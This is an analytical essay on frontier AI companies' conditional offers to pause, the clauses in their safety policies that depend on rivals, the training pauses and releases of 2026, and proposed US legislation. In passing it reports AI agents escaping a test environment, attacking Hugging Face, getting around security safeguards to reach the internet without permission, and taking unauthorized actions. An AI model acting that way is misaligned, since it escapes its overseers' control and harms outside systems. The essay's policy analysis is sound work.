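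Leaders may also misjudge what they would want if their rivals stopped. No AI company has ever been without competitors, so a leader who says he would stop if his rivals did is predicting how he would respond to a temptation he has never faced. If all the rivals did stop, the one company still training could expect to win most of their customers, and its investors would know this. Its leader might also come to think that a careful company with no competitors could build safely. A leader could therefore make the offer honestly and still go back on it.

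## Clauses about rivals in the companies' own safety policies

Written policies are somewhat harder for a company leader to abandon than remarks made in an interview. The leading developers have published policies listing the dangers they test their models for and the safeguards they will use, and several include clauses that depend on what competitors do. In the oldest of these clauses, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival. Most of the later ones let a company do less for safety because its rivals are doing less.

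### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, published its Charter in April 2018. OpenAI feared that the last stage of developing AGI would become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

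OpenAI's clause goes further in one respect than any of the 2026 offers, because a single rival could trigger it, without inspectors or an agreement among all the others. But it would not prevent AGI from being built, since OpenAI would give up its own project to help a rival's, which might well finish sooner as a result.

OpenAI itself also decides whether a rival is value-aligned and how likely it is to succeed. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, so someone who believed him and trusted Anthropic could argue that the Charter's condition was already close to being met. OpenAI could answer that the odds are lower, that Anthropic does not qualify, or that OpenAI will build powerful AI first. The Charter provides no outside judge for such a dispute and no procedure for amending the text.

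### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy on severe risks. As The Decoder explains, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to:

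- confirm rigorously that the risks in the world have actually changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it makes how far OpenAI may reduce its safeguards depend on that company. If two companies had this clause, one could cite the other's reduced safeguards as a reason to reduce its own.

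Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. Companies may be more tempted to use it now because safeguards have come to require substantial computing power. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20% in computing overhead.

As that title indicates, OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, after its agents broke out of a test environment and its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold. The company was still linking to the April 2025 update as its current framework.

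### Google DeepMind and Meta

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It reasoned that they would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection, and added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. This is looser than OpenAI's clause, which requires OpenAI to confirm what a rival has done and announce its response. Google DeepMind left itself free not to adopt a safeguard at all.

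Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, also depends on rivals, but less explicitly. Meta pledged to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, if it could not reduce the risk. A model meets that condition only if attackers could not achieve the same result with tools they already have, including other companies' models. Meta might, for example, stop work on a model because it would give amateurs the missing step in making a weapon. If a rival then released an open-weight model that provided the same step, Meta's model would no longer meet the condition, and Meta could resume work on it even though it was as dangerous as before.

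### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

Anthropic began with a much stronger promise, which was to pause if its own safeguards fell short, whatever anyone else was doing. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used much the same wording, describing the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

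Even then the promise had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the 2025 versions already made a broader exception, much like OpenAI's. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own because doing so would add little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

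Anthropic dropped the promise when it updated the policy on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this the policy's most significant update yet. The company now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

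### What now depends on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still in force in late 2026. An appendix sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a threshold for automating AI research. The last row of the table follows from what the commitments leave out.

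| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What the appendix requires |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed, for as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
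| Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily any delay |
| One is close behind and careless, or Anthropic cannot tell | No delay |

None of these commitments matches the offer to pause that Anthropic made in June. If every rival stopped, Anthropic would soon have clear evidence that nobody else was about to build a highly capable model, so the commitment in the first row would apply. Anthropic could then continue training, provided it had a strong argument that the risk was contained.

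Anthropic also admits that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in. Its commitments to delay apply only when it has clear or strong evidence, so they don't bind it when a rival's secrecy leaves it without that evidence.

Anthropic may still pause even when the appendix doesn't require it. In April Anthropic amended the policy to state this more clearly, and the current version adds that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. But this leaves Anthropic to decide at the time, which the 2023 promise was meant to avoid.

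A separate rule covers decisions to go ahead because others are doing so. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, it may still argue that its models add little to a risk that others make unavoidable. It must then publish an analysis of how it compares with competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report, along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. The Trust is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

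### Whether the threshold has been crossed

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI capabilities improve at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and in a way that seems likely to bring still faster progress. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, so a year at double the rate multiplies it by 81.

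On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. An outside review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

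It is unclear whether the commitments about rivals now apply. They concern highly capable models, and Anthropic says it met the threshold through a trend across models, without naming one that crosses it. Even if the commitments do apply, they may not require Anthropic to do anything. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei, who wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Its competitors' good practice would bind it only if it had strong evidence about every close competitor. Anthropic could therefore reach the point at which, in its own view, runaway AI research may begin, without its policy obliging it to wait.

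Other duties at this threshold do not depend on what competitors do. They include keeping logs of all critical AI development and giving an outside reviewer a nearly complete risk report if the public version leaves out anything important.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' answers

Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

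"Our rivals are doing it anyway" is a better excuse for some dangers than others. Suppose that five companies sell models that would all give a terrorist the same help, and that this help raises the chance of an attack from 1% to 6%. If one company withdraws its model, the chance stays at 6%. Each company can truthfully say that it adds nothing to the risk, although the chance would return to 1% if all five withdrew. The excuse is weakest for loss of control, the danger that company staff talk about most, because each company's systems could escape by themselves. If each of the five has an independent 3% chance of losing control, the total risk is about 14%. Any one of them could cut that substantially, to about 11.5%, by stopping alone, unless its rivals became more reckless in response.

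Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some no longer believe any AI company's safety promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Whether or not Anthropic acted in bad faith, its withdrawal of the promise to pause alone matters for its offer to stop. That promise would have been a burden to a company that didn't mean it, so it gave rivals some evidence of Anthropic's intentions. Four months after withdrawing it, Anthropic published a conditional offer that requires nothing of the company until everyone else acts.

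Anthropic can reply that keeping a promise on paper and breaking it under pressure would have been worse. That is a fair point about honesty, but in making it Anthropic would also concede that competition would probably have led it to break the promise.

### The same reasoning in two directions

A leader who offers to stop if his rivals stop is racing now and will continue unless they stop. Under OpenAI's clause, the company starts with its safeguards in place and may lower them if a rival doesn't hold back. Both positions follow from the belief that holding back is worthwhile only if rivals do the same, as in an assurance game. The spoken offer covers the case where rivals stop and the policy clause covers the case where they race, so a sincere company could publish both.

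In practice the offer and the clause are far from equal, because the offer requires every rival to hold back, while one careless rival is enough to trigger the clause. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that at least one does not is 34% with four rivals and 69% with eleven. Each additional rival makes it less likely that the company will have to stop and more likely that it will be allowed to relax its safety measures.

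The condition for relaxing a safety policy is also easier to verify than the condition for stopping. Anyone can buy access to a rival's released model and test whether it is dangerous and has weak safeguards, but it is harder to check that every rival has stopped training.

OpenAI can lower its safeguards without anyone's agreement. It has to meet its own four conditions, but it judges whether it has met them. The offer to stop, by contrast, has no effect until several companies, and in some versions two governments, have agreed to act. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead is a partial exception because it doesn't need a rival's consent, but it ends once a rival gets close.

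### Who can change the policies

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. It revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. Most of the changes were small, and one gave the Trust more power over outside reviews. But the July revision redefined the threshold that the commitments about rivals depend on. Anthropic no longer counts the threshold as crossed if AI tools merely keep progress from slowing down, no matter how much of the progress is due to them.

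At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on safeguards and management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder. Google DeepMind and Meta can also revise their frameworks without outside consent, and Google DeepMind issued a new version of its framework in September 2025.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and explain any material change within 30 days. OpenAI and Anthropic comply mainly through documents other than the policies that contain their clauses about rivals. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal obligations, while the company will "continue to use and evolve" the Preparedness Framework as its own approach. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for the Act and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The clauses are therefore in the documents that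 the companies can rewrite most freely.

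## What the companies did after calling for restraint

No leader has broken a conditional offer by continuing to train models, because the companies' rivals have not all stopped. Releasing models, buying chips and raising money are therefore not good evidence of whether the offers were sincere.

A company's sincerity is easier to judge from what it did to bring about a general slowdown and what it gave up without waiting for its rivals, because an insincere company has less reason to do either. But a company with no interest in a general stop might still halt a training run that threatened its own business, or delay a product that wasn't ready, so it matters whether such a company would have taken each step anyway.

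### Training pauses in August and September

OpenAI announced a slowdown ten days after it endorsed the employees' letter in July. It said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model, and that it was pausing work and slowing the model's development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). On 18 August, OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was responding to both the evidence about Astra and its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

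Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing to deploy. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. OpenAI used the time to tighten and test its research environments. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI was also under political pressure by then, with Senator Bernie Sanders threatening action in the Senate, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms*.

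*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reported on 1 September that Anthropic had stopped part of its training, although it had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed. In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

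So both companies stopped some of their training without asking whether their rivals would do the same. They don't seem to have lost their positions as a result. In mid-November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among all models and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. A frontier developer can evidently survive pausing part of its training for a few weeks.

These pauses are weak evidence that either company wants a general stop, though. A developer whose models keep breaking out of their test environments risks lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Even a company that cared only about winning would probably have paused to fix its models.

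### Releases and stock-market listings

The companies kept releasing new models after Amodei's September essay. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that month, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about three months after slowing work on the first Astra model. Google DeepMind released models even faster, and Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, as its fourth in seven weeks.

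Developers had probably begun much of the work on these models before September, so the releases can't show whether anyone slowed down after the essay. A change of pace would show up in models released in 2027.

Musk's company, SpaceX, is trying to catch up. On 10 November, two months after he endorsed a slower pace, Musk admitted that his forthcoming Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5 and predicted that Grok 5 would overtake it within two or three months, International Business Times UK reported. A company that is behind gives up more by agreeing to stop, because its rivals would keep their lead. Neither SpaceX nor Google appears to have announced a delay like those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

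The companies were also raising money on a scale that is hard to reconcile with slowing down. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. The prospectus, which leaked in September, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Computing power is a frontier developer's main expense, so much of the money will probably pay for bigger training runs and for the chips that serve customers.

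By contrast, Basu reports that on 29 September Altman said OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". If safety was the real reason, OpenAI gave up something that Anthropic did not. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so the delay wasn't leaving it short of capital. It also had other reasons to wait. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

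Staying private might still make it easier for Altman to accept a costly slowdown later.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On the same day, 29 September, six companies signed the accord on AI safety that Trump had sought. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for OpenAI. The text fits on one page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino lists the four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have:

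1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

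None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models or requires it to stop if the auditor finds a serious fault. That probably explains why Zuckerberg and Huang could sign, though both had rejected a coordinated slowdown earlier in the month.

The accord's signatories also declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted by Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. By contrast, a leader who offers to stop if his rivals stop implies that no company can solve the problem by itself. Amodei signed the accord and has made such an offer. The two positions are compatible, since audits are useful at any pace of development, but the accord did nothing to meet his condition that rivals also stop.

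Signing the accord required little change from the companies. Deutscher notes that they already followed several of its practices. The accord creates no legal duties, though its signatories say it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president welcomed the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

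The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could also use those meetings to negotiate a common pace of development, though the accord doesn't require them to discuss one. Rivals who mean to slow down together need such a forum, especially when antitrust law makes them wary of talking privately.

### Anthropic's steps of 30 November

Anthropic made its clearest sacrifice eleven days after it went public, when Amodei announced in his second essay on pacing that the company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November until January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

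Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from building its models to safety and security work. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), the company had also repaired over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and, to make its models harder to steal, had built computing clusters with tightly limited access. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) that Anthropic had begun to check major new training methods for their effects on alignment and monitoring before using them.

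| Step | What Anthropic gives up | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts at least six weeks late | Part of its lead over rivals | Evaluators with access could confirm the start date, but the original schedule was private |
| More than 100 staff move to safety and security | Their work on stronger models | Employees could expose a false number, but what each person now works on is hard to see |
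| 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve future ones | Two weeks of its best research assistant, each time | Internal usage logs, if evaluators may read them |
| General release of new frontier models waits for better detection of misuse | Sales | Whether a model is on sale, but not whether it was otherwise ready |
| Embedded evaluators | Secrecy, and some control over bad news | The evaluators can report what they see, within the terms of their access |
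| Security repairs and restricted clusters | Engineers' time and some convenience | Very little, since a count of problems does not reveal how serious they were |

Most of these steps are hard to check from outside, but embedded evaluators could help check nearly all the others. Bringing in these evaluators is also the only step that Anthropic promised in September and then carried out. Amodei writes that the company has since begun working with them. This is a stronger signal than the number of security repairs.

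If Anthropic leads its nearest American rival by three months, the six-week delay could use up almost half of that lead. Its smaller research projects continue, and Amodei says these will make up "some (but far from all) of the delay".

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement of the six-week delay. The week before, they had dipped below their offering price of $83, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter essay that cites Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and rumours about an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated all weekend. Still, the rise counts against the idea that shareholders automatically punish a company for slowing down. Perhaps they took the delay as a sign of good management, or thought six weeks too short to matter. The timing also helped Anthropic, because it had already collected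 its $81 billion.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is so low largely because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever the company's researchers have learned since November.

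Anthropic may lose weeks of commercial advantage, while AI development overall is delayed by days. On these numbers, the delay works better as a signal of restraint than as a way to slow the field.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect, if Anthropic keeps it up. Lifland estimates that applying it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are medians of very wide ranges. Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic has imposed on itself. That would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

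One would expect that gap from a company that wants a common rule but fears falling behind without one, but also from a company that wants credit for the idea while making only a small fraction of the sacrifice. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first small step.

Olle Häggström, a critic of the race to superintelligence, thinks Amodei's plan slows development far too little. In September he compared it to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the driver needs to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he changes the 50 to 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the takeoff of self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, which overstates the delay because Anthropic's researchers can keep using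 the previous model while they wait for the new one.

Anthropic's wording also leaves it some freedom. The rule covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" and "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", but Anthropic decides which models and research qualify. A team could use a new model in its first two weeks to build better tests or speed up ordinary software, and some of that work would also help the next model. Evaluators could judge such cases only if the company let them see what its researchers were doing.

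Even so, the November steps come closest to a sacrifice made to slow down, of everything the companies did between July and December. No accident forced Anthropic to take them, its models were ranked first at the time, and Lotz reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantages of slowing down. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts it in the near term, and at other times doesn't.

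### Work towards a joint slowdown

Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to persuade other companies to show restraint, but mostly through talk. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman took OpenAI's employees through three proposals for pacing AI that the industry had discussed. It predicted that OpenAI would find out how hard it is to pace the technology at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on how to do it. On 30 November Altman and Brockman published the essay in which OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence and asked AI companies to set shared safety standards.

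OpenAI's proposal would need its rivals' consent, and OpenAI announced less about its own conduct in that essay than Anthropic did on the same day. But OpenAI had held back its largest training run in August, and Altman had said in September that putting more weight on safety was worth the drawbacks to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, Bloomberg reported. That is a commercial reason to slow down even if rivals don't.

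杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, is pushing for a global system of AI safety regulation and hopes to secure an agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Amodei supported the effort in December and said that no single company or country could do the work alone. Voicing support commits a chief executive to little, but this process could one day meet his condition for stopping, and it includes China, which belongs to the G20.

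Some of Amodei's other lobbying is in tension with his call for restraint. Mowshowitz identifies three bills that Amodei asks Congress to pass to address worries about China: the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. All three concern export controls on chips or chipmaking equipment. They would help protect the American lead but would not make Beijing more willing to join a pause.

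Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, before reaching an international deal, partly to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a unilateral American pause, even by the whole industry. His position avoids the risk that China would use a pause to catch up, but it also gives China no evidence that the United States would ever stop.

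### The bills before Congress

The companies could show more directly that they want binding limits by supporting a bill in Congress, because a law would also apply to their American rivals. None of the main proposals has become law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in December in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards |
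| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Require government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some harms to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Sanders, who threatened action in August, has called for a ban.

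The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the leaders say they want. It is the only one of the three bills that would let the government control the pace of AI development, so a company that said it could not slow down alone would have its U.S. rivals held to the same limits. The MONITOR Act would apply when a model is released, so a developer could still train a much stronger model and use it privately for research, which is where Amodei and Altman both see the danger of recursive self-improvement.

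Anthropic's stated policy overlaps with much of the draft. Amodei wants a law with embedded evaluators and a speed limit, and he wants the government to be able to block training as well as release. He also opposes any broad ban on state regulation. He may object to the draft's rule making developers liable for their models' unintended actions, which could cover harm that a careful company failed to foresee. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that companies should answer for harms they cause when they "fail to exercise reasonable care".

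Amodei's essay presents an early outline of possible legislation, so Anthropic remains free to oppose any particular draft over its details. OpenAI has been less specific. Its September statements favour international approaches and a federal framework, but they do not make clear whether it would accept a regulator that could halt one of its training runs. Google, Meta and SpaceX have jointly gone no further than the accord, which says that laws might eventually make sense.

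Publicly endorsing the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act would be a bigger commitment for a company than publishing another essay, because the bill might pass. It would then bind every developer subject to American law, whether or not the company's rivals agreed. It would not cover Chinese developers, so a leader whose condition for stopping includes China could support such a bill only as a form of pacing.

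Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028. If the danger is as close as Amodei feared in September, the companies would have to slow down for at least a year before the law required it.

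## The charge that the statements deflect responsibility

Critics say that a leader who offers to stop if everyone else stops is passing responsibility to his rivals, to governments or to China. To test that charge, it helps to say what deflection would consist of. An offer deflects responsibility if:

1. it answers a demand that the speaker could have met alone;
2. it sets a condition that the speaker expects to fail;
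3. the speaker then makes no real effort to bring the condition about.

The charge that these statements deflect responsibility fails if the speaker could not have met the demand alone, because he then has no responsibility of his own to pass on. It also fails if he thinks his rivals might stop, because he is then taking a real risk that they will accept. And it fails if he works to get them to stop, because he has then taken on part of the job himself.

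| Offer | Could the speaker meet the demand alone? | Did the speaker expect the condition to fail? | Effort towards the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January 2026 | No, because Chang asked about a general pause | He called the cooperation hard to achieve | Endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes, because Reichstadter had asked the company to stop | It gave no odds | Promised research on verification, and later let evaluators in |
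| Amodei, December 2026 | Only in part, because he could pause Anthropic but not the world | Yes | Supports British-led talks, but also asks Congress for stricter export controls |

Hassabis's answer fails the first test only because of the question he was asked. If a protester had asked him to halt Google DeepMind's own training, the same "I think so, if everyone does" would have been much closer to deflection. The third test should count only effort that makes the condition more likely to be met. Anthropic's safety research may be valuable, but it does not make China more likely to join a pause.

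None of this measures honesty. A leader could mean every word of his offer and still deflect, if he did nothing about it afterwards.

### "They could just stop"

When the employees' letter appeared in July, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop," The Next Web reported. Most of the signatories could resign but don't have the authority to halt a training run. The objection applies to the few who do, above all Amodei.

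The companies' best reply is that a company that stops alone loses influence without lowering the risk, because its rivals hire its researchers, win its customers and carry on. The economist Christian Catalini raised the same point about countries, asking why China would wait if American companies pace themselves.

This is too strong as a claim about risk. Suppose one company does 30% of the research that moves the frontier, and rivals pick up two thirds of that work when it stops. The field still slows by 10%. It keeps its old speed only if rivals replace all of the work. Amodei grants that a leading company accelerates the field, so he can hardly hold that its departure would change nothing. Anthropic was more careful in June, when it said only that a pause by one company would achieve much less than a joint one.

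The claim about influence is better. A company that quits cannot show rivals that a safety practice works. It also loses its staff and customers, through whom Amodei says it puts pressure on rivals. But Amodei accepts that a company can exert some of this pressure without leading, and Mowshowitz emphasizes this point because it means Anthropic could give up first place and keep much of its influence. The reply is therefore a fair answer to Sinofsky, who asked the companies to stop, but a weak one to somebody who asks them to fall back a few months.

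OpenAI and Anthropic have also stopped some training without their rivals doing the same. They therefore can't argue that competition rules out any stop, though they can still argue that a long one would ruin them.

### Sacks's dare

David Sacks made a version of the objection that is harder to answer. He chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026. Within about a day of Amodei's September essay, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his advice that, if they did not want superintelligence, the simplest course was "for you to agree not to build it". *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) presents this as a challenge to the idea that companies need Washington's permission.

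Sinofsky demanded that each company stop by itself, and a company can answer that the others would carry on. Sacks instead told the two companies to agree with each other. He regards them as a duopoly, and if he is right, each could meet most of the other's stated condition by stopping.

He objected to what the companies wanted in return. He wrote that they should stop pretending the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. In a Bloomberg interview that the Chinese news site ifeng summarised, he said that a company's basic duty is to make its own products safe, and that Amodei's proposals felt like bargaining. He was willing to accept transparency and audit rules if the auditors were truly independent.

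The companies have several answers. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX also compete at or near the frontier, and Chinese developers are not far behind, so it is not a duopoly. An agreement between competitors to hold back a product is also the kind that antitrust law exists to prevent, so Sacks was daring them to do something legally risky while opposing the change that would make it safe. Amodei has said that regulation should not weaken liability, and that obeying a new AI law should not shield a company from being sued. That removes one of Sacks's complaints, though Amodei wrote it more than two months later.

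Sacks's own alternative has a serious gap, because courts award damages after the harm, and a company that caused a catastrophe could not pay for it. Constantin notes that the European Union was due to start treating standalone software as a product under strict liability on 9 December, so that an injured person need not prove the maker was careless. Strict liability gives developers a stronger reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but does much less to prevent a loss of control whose damages would be many times what the company is worth. Mowshowitz, who wants to keep liability, similarly says that the incentives do not align.

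Still, the dare exposed a weakness. Altman conceded that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. By early December the two companies had announced separate measures but no agreement with each other. Neither had published the text of an agreement it would sign if the law allowed, though it could have done so without slowing down.

Sacks opposes an industry-wide slowdown and told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Congress and the president could limit American developers by law without anyone else's consent, but Sacks put the responsibility on the companies. OpenAI had argued the reverse in a June report, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which said that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules. Treasury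 Secretary Bessent had pointed to China.

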